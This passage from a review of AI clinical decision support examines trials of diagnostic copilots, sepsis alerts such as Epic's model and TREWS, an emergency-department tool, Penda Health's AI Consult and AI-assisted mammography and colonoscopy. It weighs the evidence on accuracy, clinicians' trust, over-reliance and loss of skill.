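Doctors work out a diagnosis while questioning the patient, so advice given during a consultation can also affect which questions they ask. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested a system that listens to the conversation, displays a changing list of possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and suggests questions and examinations. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the system.

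Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient who presented deliberately difficult cases. They included the right diagnosis in their top three in 74.6% of consultations with AI and 62.3% without it, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Their first choice was right in 57.0% of consultations with AI and 47.8% without it, but this difference was not statistically significant. Physicians without AI could not use reference sources either, so the system might add less in an ordinary clinic. Consultations with AI took about 35 seconds (10.7%) longer.

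The researchers also ran the system in the background of the unassisted consultations to estimate how often physicians would have made the AI's mistakes anyway. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations with AI and 38.8% of those without. The 17-point difference is a sign of over-reliance, but it was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 36.8).

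The AI appeared to raise accuracy by 43.9 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lower it by 7.7 points on the easiest. However, the researchers defined difficulty by how often unassisted physicians missed the diagnosis, and each case had only about three unassisted attempts. Some cases probably counted as hard because those few physicians happened to do badly, which would exaggerate the AI's benefit on them. The same problem affects the finding that weaker physicians gained most.

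Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, studied how a conversational system should lay out its explanations. Each of 22 general practitioners diagnosed lung disease in 40 cases, choosing from three options. The AI was wrong more often in half of the cases than in the other half.

| Format of the explanation | Accuracy | Time per case (seconds) | Mental workload | Trust (1 to 5) |
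|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 97.3% | 93 | 6.9 | 4.1 |
| Flowchart | 95.5% | 106 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Table | 96.8% | 88 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Highlighted text | 96.4% | 92 | 7.9 | 4.2 |

The format had no significant effect on accuracy, but nearly every answer was right, so the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect. Format may matter more in harder cases, such as those where the radiologists in Spitzer's study often followed a wrong diagnosis at the top of a list of five.

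The format did affect speed, and the fastest format depended on the AI's reliability. Decision trees were quickest with the more reliable AI, at 79 seconds. With the less reliable AI, they took 107 seconds, possibly because physicians checked its reasoning more carefully, and tables were quickest, at 91 seconds. Physicians trusted highlighted text most and chose it most often as their favourite, many because it was familiar, but it did not make them more accurate.

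### Making clinicians stop and think

A cognitive forcing function is an interruption meant to replace a quick judgement with deliberate analysis. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that a doctor must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Software can apply the idea by asking for the user's answer before showing the AI's advice, delaying the advice, showing it only on request, or asking the user why it might be wrong.

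Buçinca and colleagues found that interruptions that force people to deliberate reduced lay people's over-reliance on AI more than ordinary explanations did. But people often found the most effective versions frustrating or cumbersome, and forced deliberation can take more time. Clinicians may object too. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study in which ophthalmologists disliked measures against bias because these added steps to their work, such as justifying certain decisions.

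Forcing people to deliberate doesn't always reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forced deliberation failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. If clinicians respond in the same way, forced deliberation may be least effective for those who most need a prompt to think carefully.

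A 20-second prompt on each of 50 radiographs would also add about 17 minutes to a radiologist's day. Showing the prompt only on the ten radiographs where the AI is least certain would cut this to just over three minutes, but the radiologist would get no prompt when the AI was confident and wrong.

Asking doctors more specific questions might be worth the time. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) proposes AI tools that draw doctors' attention to overlooked or contradictory evidence and to competing explanations. "Could heart failure explain the swollen ankles?" gives a doctor something to check, while "Are you sure?" may only make her hesitate. However, an AI that has missed heart failure may also miss the importance of the swollen ankles. A second model or a fixed checklist would be less likely to make the same mistake.

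### Adapting explanations to the clinician

Persuasive written explanations led lay people in Xu's experiment to accept more wrong advice, while the specialists in the kidney trial often rejected correct advice. Software could therefore show different explanations to different users. In the experiment by Solomon and colleagues, radiologists who received correct advice were about 50% accurate with heat maps, 60% with the diagnosis alone and 65% with comparison images. Other physicians did about equally well with heat maps and comparison images. These results are weak evidence for hiding heat maps from radiologists, because each of the 25 radiologists saw only about two heat maps with correct advice, so a 10-point difference amounts to about five readings.

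Adapting an explanation to a clinician's expertise requires the software to judge that expertise, and it may get this wrong. In the previous section's example, an explanation raised specialists' accuracy by 6 points and lowered trainees' accuracy by 6. Suppose half of the users are specialists, and the software shows the explanation only to people it classifies as specialists. If it classifies a share *r* of each group correctly, then:

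average gain = 0.5 × *r* × 6 − 0.5 × (1 − *r*) × 6 = 6*r* − 3

The average gain is 2.4 points if the software classifies 90% of users correctly, 1.2 points at 70%, and zero at 50%. The trainees it misclassifies as specialists still lose 6 points each.

A record of each doctor's past decisions would be a more precise basis for this judgement than her job title, but the software would need many cases with confirmed diagnoses, and her skill may change. Doctors might also reasonably object to such a record, because a hospital could use it in performance reviews and a patient's lawyer might ask to see it. Mastrianni and colleagues cite a study in which some intensive care and emergency physicians preferred summaries of information to risk scores that could challenge their authority, and these physicians would probably like a score of their own ability even less.

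Clinicians could choose their own explanations instead, but results from Chu and colleagues suggest they might choose what feels familiar rather than what improves their decisions. Developers could also adapt a system to a profession without scoring individuals. Everett and colleagues describe an example in which Wilder and colleagues trained a model for detecting breast cancer in lymph nodes to help most where pathologists as a group are weakest.

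Software can also adapt its advice to the doctor's answer instead of her ability. If she enters heart failure and the AI suggests pneumonia, the software can show the findings that distinguish the two. The system that Everett and colleagues built did something similar when it critiqued both the doctor's diagnoses and its own. The doctor has to give her answer first, but the software doesn't need a record of her ability.

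## What happens to AI advice in working clinics?

In most of the experiments described so far, clinicians had little to do except judge the advice. On a hospital ward, an alert about one patient may appear while a nurse is giving drugs to another, and the doctor may already know the information in it. An alert helps a patient only if it is correct, gives staff new information and leads them to take effective action.

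Suppose 70 of 1,000 hospital patients have sepsis, and software flags 42 of them. Staff are already treating 30 of those 42 and respond quickly to the alerts for 8 of the other 12. If earlier treatment saves one in 20 such patients, the software prevents 0.4 deaths per 1,000 patients. That would be worth having across a large health system, but only an enormous trial could detect it.

Few studies examine AI advice in working clinics. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviews 50 studies, of which only 12 tested software prospectively or in real time. Six reported how often clinicians used the software, which ranged from 45% to 89% of eligible cases.

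### Two sepsis alerts

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. It scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

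Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis while generating alerts on 18% of all patients. Out of 1,000 patients, about 180 would have alerts, and only about 23 of those would have sepsis. The model also rarely caught cases that clinicians had missed.

Epic had reported much better results for its sepsis prediction tool. One of the Michigan researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined the onset of sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The choice of definition would not change the number of alerts staff receive.

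For *End user experience of a widely used artificial intelligence based sepsis system*, Owoyemi, Okpara and colleagues (2024) interviewed five doctors and five nurses who used the original model in Chicago. These clinicians dismissed alerts that conflicted with their own assessment, interrupted urgent work or concerned patients whom staff were already evaluating for sepsis. The alerts did not clearly explain what had triggered them, and staff could not reopen one after closing it, so nurses struggled to discuss them with doctors. All five people who saw alerts once a day or less liked the system, but only one of the five who saw them more often did.

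Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the original at every site. For the cases it caught, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

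Most alerts were still false. When Wong and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital can't simply copy another's. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the original.

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, did better in use. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that it generated 31,591 alerts over two years at five hospitals, about one for every 15 patient visits. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of them, compared with response rates of 6% to 45% for most such systems.

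| | Epic, original version | Epic, new version | TREWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged | about 33% | 60% (set by the researchers) | 82% |
| Flagged patients or alerts with sepsis | about 13% | 13–26% | 38% of alerts that staff evaluated |
| Staff response | not measured | not measured | 89% of alerts evaluated |

The studies defined sepsis and counted alerts differently, so the table is only a rough comparison. Staff may have kept responding to TREWS partly because they found sepsis in more than a third of the alerts they checked.

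### Did prompt responses save lives?

A 2022 study of TREWS examined 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for symptoms and severity of illness, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

Prompt confirmation may not have caused the difference. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* explains that patients whose alerts went unconfirmed for longer may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which could have harmed them with or without the software.

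An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a sepsis alert has no effect on survival. On quiet shifts, 14% of 1,000 patients with sepsis die, and staff promptly confirm 80% of the alerts. On busy shifts, 20% of another 1,000 die, and staff promptly confirm only 40%. Altogether, 16% of the 1,200 patients with prompt confirmation die (192), compared with 18.5% of the other 800 (148), so the alert appears to reduce mortality by 2.5 percentage points.

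The study could also underestimate the benefit if staff respond fastest to the patients who look most ill and the adjustment misses part of that difference. Every patient in the analysis had an alert, so the study compares faster responses with slower ones, not TREWS with ordinary care. A trial that randomly switched the alerts on or off for different wards would answer the more useful question of whether having the system saves lives.

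### How staff came to trust the alert

Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one hospital that used TREWS. None fully understood the machine learning behind it, and some wrongly believed it checked measurements against fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had. They did not think understanding the reasons for an individual alert would change their decisions. The software could show which factors had contributed to a score, but staff had little time to look.

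They trusted the system mostly because they had watched how it behaved with different patients, heard colleagues recommend it and read about how its developers had tested it. One emergency doctor wanted to know whether the patients in those tests resembled her own. Staff could also question the developers and ask for changes.

One of these changes made alerts easier to check. After feedback from clinicians, the developers programmed TREWS to wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone. Some warnings therefore came later, but a doctor who went to the bedside could find something wrong. Waiting gives up part of the main advantage of prediction, which is warning before symptoms appear, but it was probably sensible because an early warning doesn't help if staff dismiss it.

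The interviews took place at a single hospital with unusually high use of the system. People do not always know why they trust something, and the interviews can't show whether clinicians' trust matched the system's accuracy. Several clinicians worried that colleagues would stop making their own assessments and just follow the system's advice.

### When clinicians ask for an explanation

Staff at an HIV clinic in South Carolina were more interested in explanations. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 of them a mock-up of software that predicts whether a patient's treatment will stop controlling the virus. For each of three hypothetical patients, the mock-up displayed a risk level and a list of contributing factors generated by LIME.

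One participant said they would open the explanation only if the AI's risk level differed from their own impression. That saves time, but if the clinician and the AI both wrongly consider a patient low-risk, the clinician won't open the explanation, even if it would have shown that the model was using an outdated test result.

Others wanted an explanation they could act on. One said that if a patient's lack of transport accounted for half of the risk, he would fix that first. Another said he could already judge the risk from the patient's viral load and needed to know what he could change. That is reasonable, but a LIME list can't show what to change, because a factor can raise a model's score without causing treatment to fail.

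These were opinions about a mock-up, and busy clinicians might open explanations less often than they expect. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) recorded how 16 kidney and pregnancy specialists used a working system. Senior clinicians explored the data behind its predictions more than junior ones did. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, junior clinicians may be the least likely to check an AI's reasons, even though they most need to. With the system, participants reported less mental effort and more confidence, but their accuracy did not change significantly.

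### An emergency department tool that doctors stopped opening

*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, October 2026) summarises a trial published in *Nature Medicine*. The trial tested SHAKED, a system built on several language models, for four weeks in a busy emergency department. It included 1,138 patients across two parallel units, only one of which could use the system. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events.

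Doctors' use of the AI advice fell from 68% to 30% over the study. Each additional hour on shift also lowered the odds that a doctor would open it by 28% (confidence interval 17% to 38%). At that rate, a doctor who used it for 60% of patients at the start of a shift would use it for about 29% after four hours and 10% after eight. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. Fatigue may explain part of the decline within a shift, but crowding or a growing number of patients whom the doctor has already assessed might also explain it. Fatigue within shifts doesn't easily explain the decline over four weeks, unless the shifts also became longer or harder. Doctors may have lost interest once the tool was no longer new, or learned which cases it helped with. They were about three times as likely to use it when they needed a radiology consultation,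 which suggests that they were choosing when to use it and not just giving up on it.

In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists under time pressure relied slightly more on the AI. They may have differed from the emergency doctors because the AI's estimate was already on their screen, whereas the emergency doctors had to open the software. People in a hurry may accept advice they can already see and skip advice that takes effort to get. If so, showing every recommendation automatically would increase use, but it would also expose doctors to more wrong advice when they are least able to check it.

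Studies of some emergency tools have reported clearer benefits, such as faster treatment of heart attacks. But only eight of the 20 studies in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* tested a tool in a live or prospective setting, and most of those were single-centre studies.

### Good advice, partly followed

Penda Health runs private primary care clinics in Nairobi and neighbouring Kiambu. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. Penda's AI Consult tool uses an OpenAI language model to check the notes automatically as a clinical officer writes them, and shows a red alert if something looks wrong or harmful.

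In a 2025 study of about 40,000 visits that Penda ran with OpenAI, Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by physicians who reviewed the records. Penda also coached clinicians to respond to the alerts, and the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell. The clinicians also got practice and feedback on their performance, so it is unclear how much the coaching contributed.

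The later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. It assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, then running on GPT-4o, and added no incentives to use it. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it.

After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment probably changed the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. The researchers estimate that the tool's true effect lies between 13 fewer failures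 and one more per 1,000 patients. That range rules out a large benefit, but a smaller one could still be useful, particularly as the tool cost four US cents per patient.

An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and what the clinical officers did about them.

| Panel's view of the AI's advice | Share | Clinical officer's response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% | Followed it fully | 19.5% |
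| Neutral | 4.0% | Followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 4.2% | Did not follow it | 23.2% |

The panel considered the clinical officer's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. Full acceptances and refusals together made up only 42.7% of cases, so even if all of them were unjustified, at least half of the partial responses must have been too. Under-reliance therefore seems to have been much more common than over-reliance, and it limited what the tool could achieve. Some partial responses may have had practical reasons that the records did not show, such as a patient who could not pay for a test.

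Negative attitudes do not seem to have been the main obstacle. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026), cited in the trial report, found that clinical officers saw the tool as an aid that made them more thorough and left them in control. As in the experiments on trust, people can think well of a system without following its advice.

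Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinical officer had used AI Consult. This could mean better care, but the tool also prompts clinicians to write more complete notes, and reviewers may rate the same care more highly when the notes are better. The trial found no significant change in antibiotic prescribing for fever or in treatment for high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with AI, which was more than the cost of running the model.

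Penda already audited its clinics and gave clinicians feedback, so the tool may have had less to improve there than elsewhere. Clinical officers in the two groups also worked side by side and could share what they had learned. A newer model might give better advice, but nearly 92% of the reviewed advice was already acceptable, so getting clinicians to act on it would probably help more.

### One reader instead of two

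In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial compared this with a system in which software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the results for all 105,934 women. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the screen-reading workload by 44%.

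The trial's latest analysis counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings after a clear mammogram. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI was no worse. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

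In the trial, AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, by about 0.2 per 1,000. The other extra cancers would probably have appeared at a later screening or, in some cases, never have caused harm. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it is unknown how many lives earlier detection saved, if any, or how many women were treated unnecessarily for harmless cancers.

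The workflow saved radiologists' time, however the AI's output was explained, because one radiologist instead of two read most of the images. The cause of the higher detection rate is less certain, since the risk scores, the marks on the images and the second readings of high-risk mammograms may all have contributed. Separating their effects would require a trial in which some radiologists saw the scores without the marks. Even so, the trial shows that a hospital can gain a great deal from deciding who reads which image, without first working out how to explain the AI's output.

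### Skills after the AI arrives

Colonoscopy software highlights possible adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they did not. Most of the additional adenomas were small.

In a 2025 study that the review also covers, Budzyń and colleagues examined how doctors who had become used to such software performed without it. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards, which would mean 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 unaided procedures.

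Doctors may have become less attentive because they expected the software to point things out. But the study only compared two periods, and other things may have changed between them, such as the mix of patients or how busy the doctors were. Selection is a particular problem because only some colonoscopies in the second period used AI. If doctors tended to switch the software on for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find, and the detection rate in that group would have fallen even if the doctors had lost no skill.

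A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them work without it on similar patients. Repeating the unaided test a few weeks later would show whether any lost skill returned. Until someone does this, a hospital can watch for loss of skill by scheduling some unaided procedures at random and comparing each doctor's detection rate over time, although the patients in those procedures would go without the software's help.
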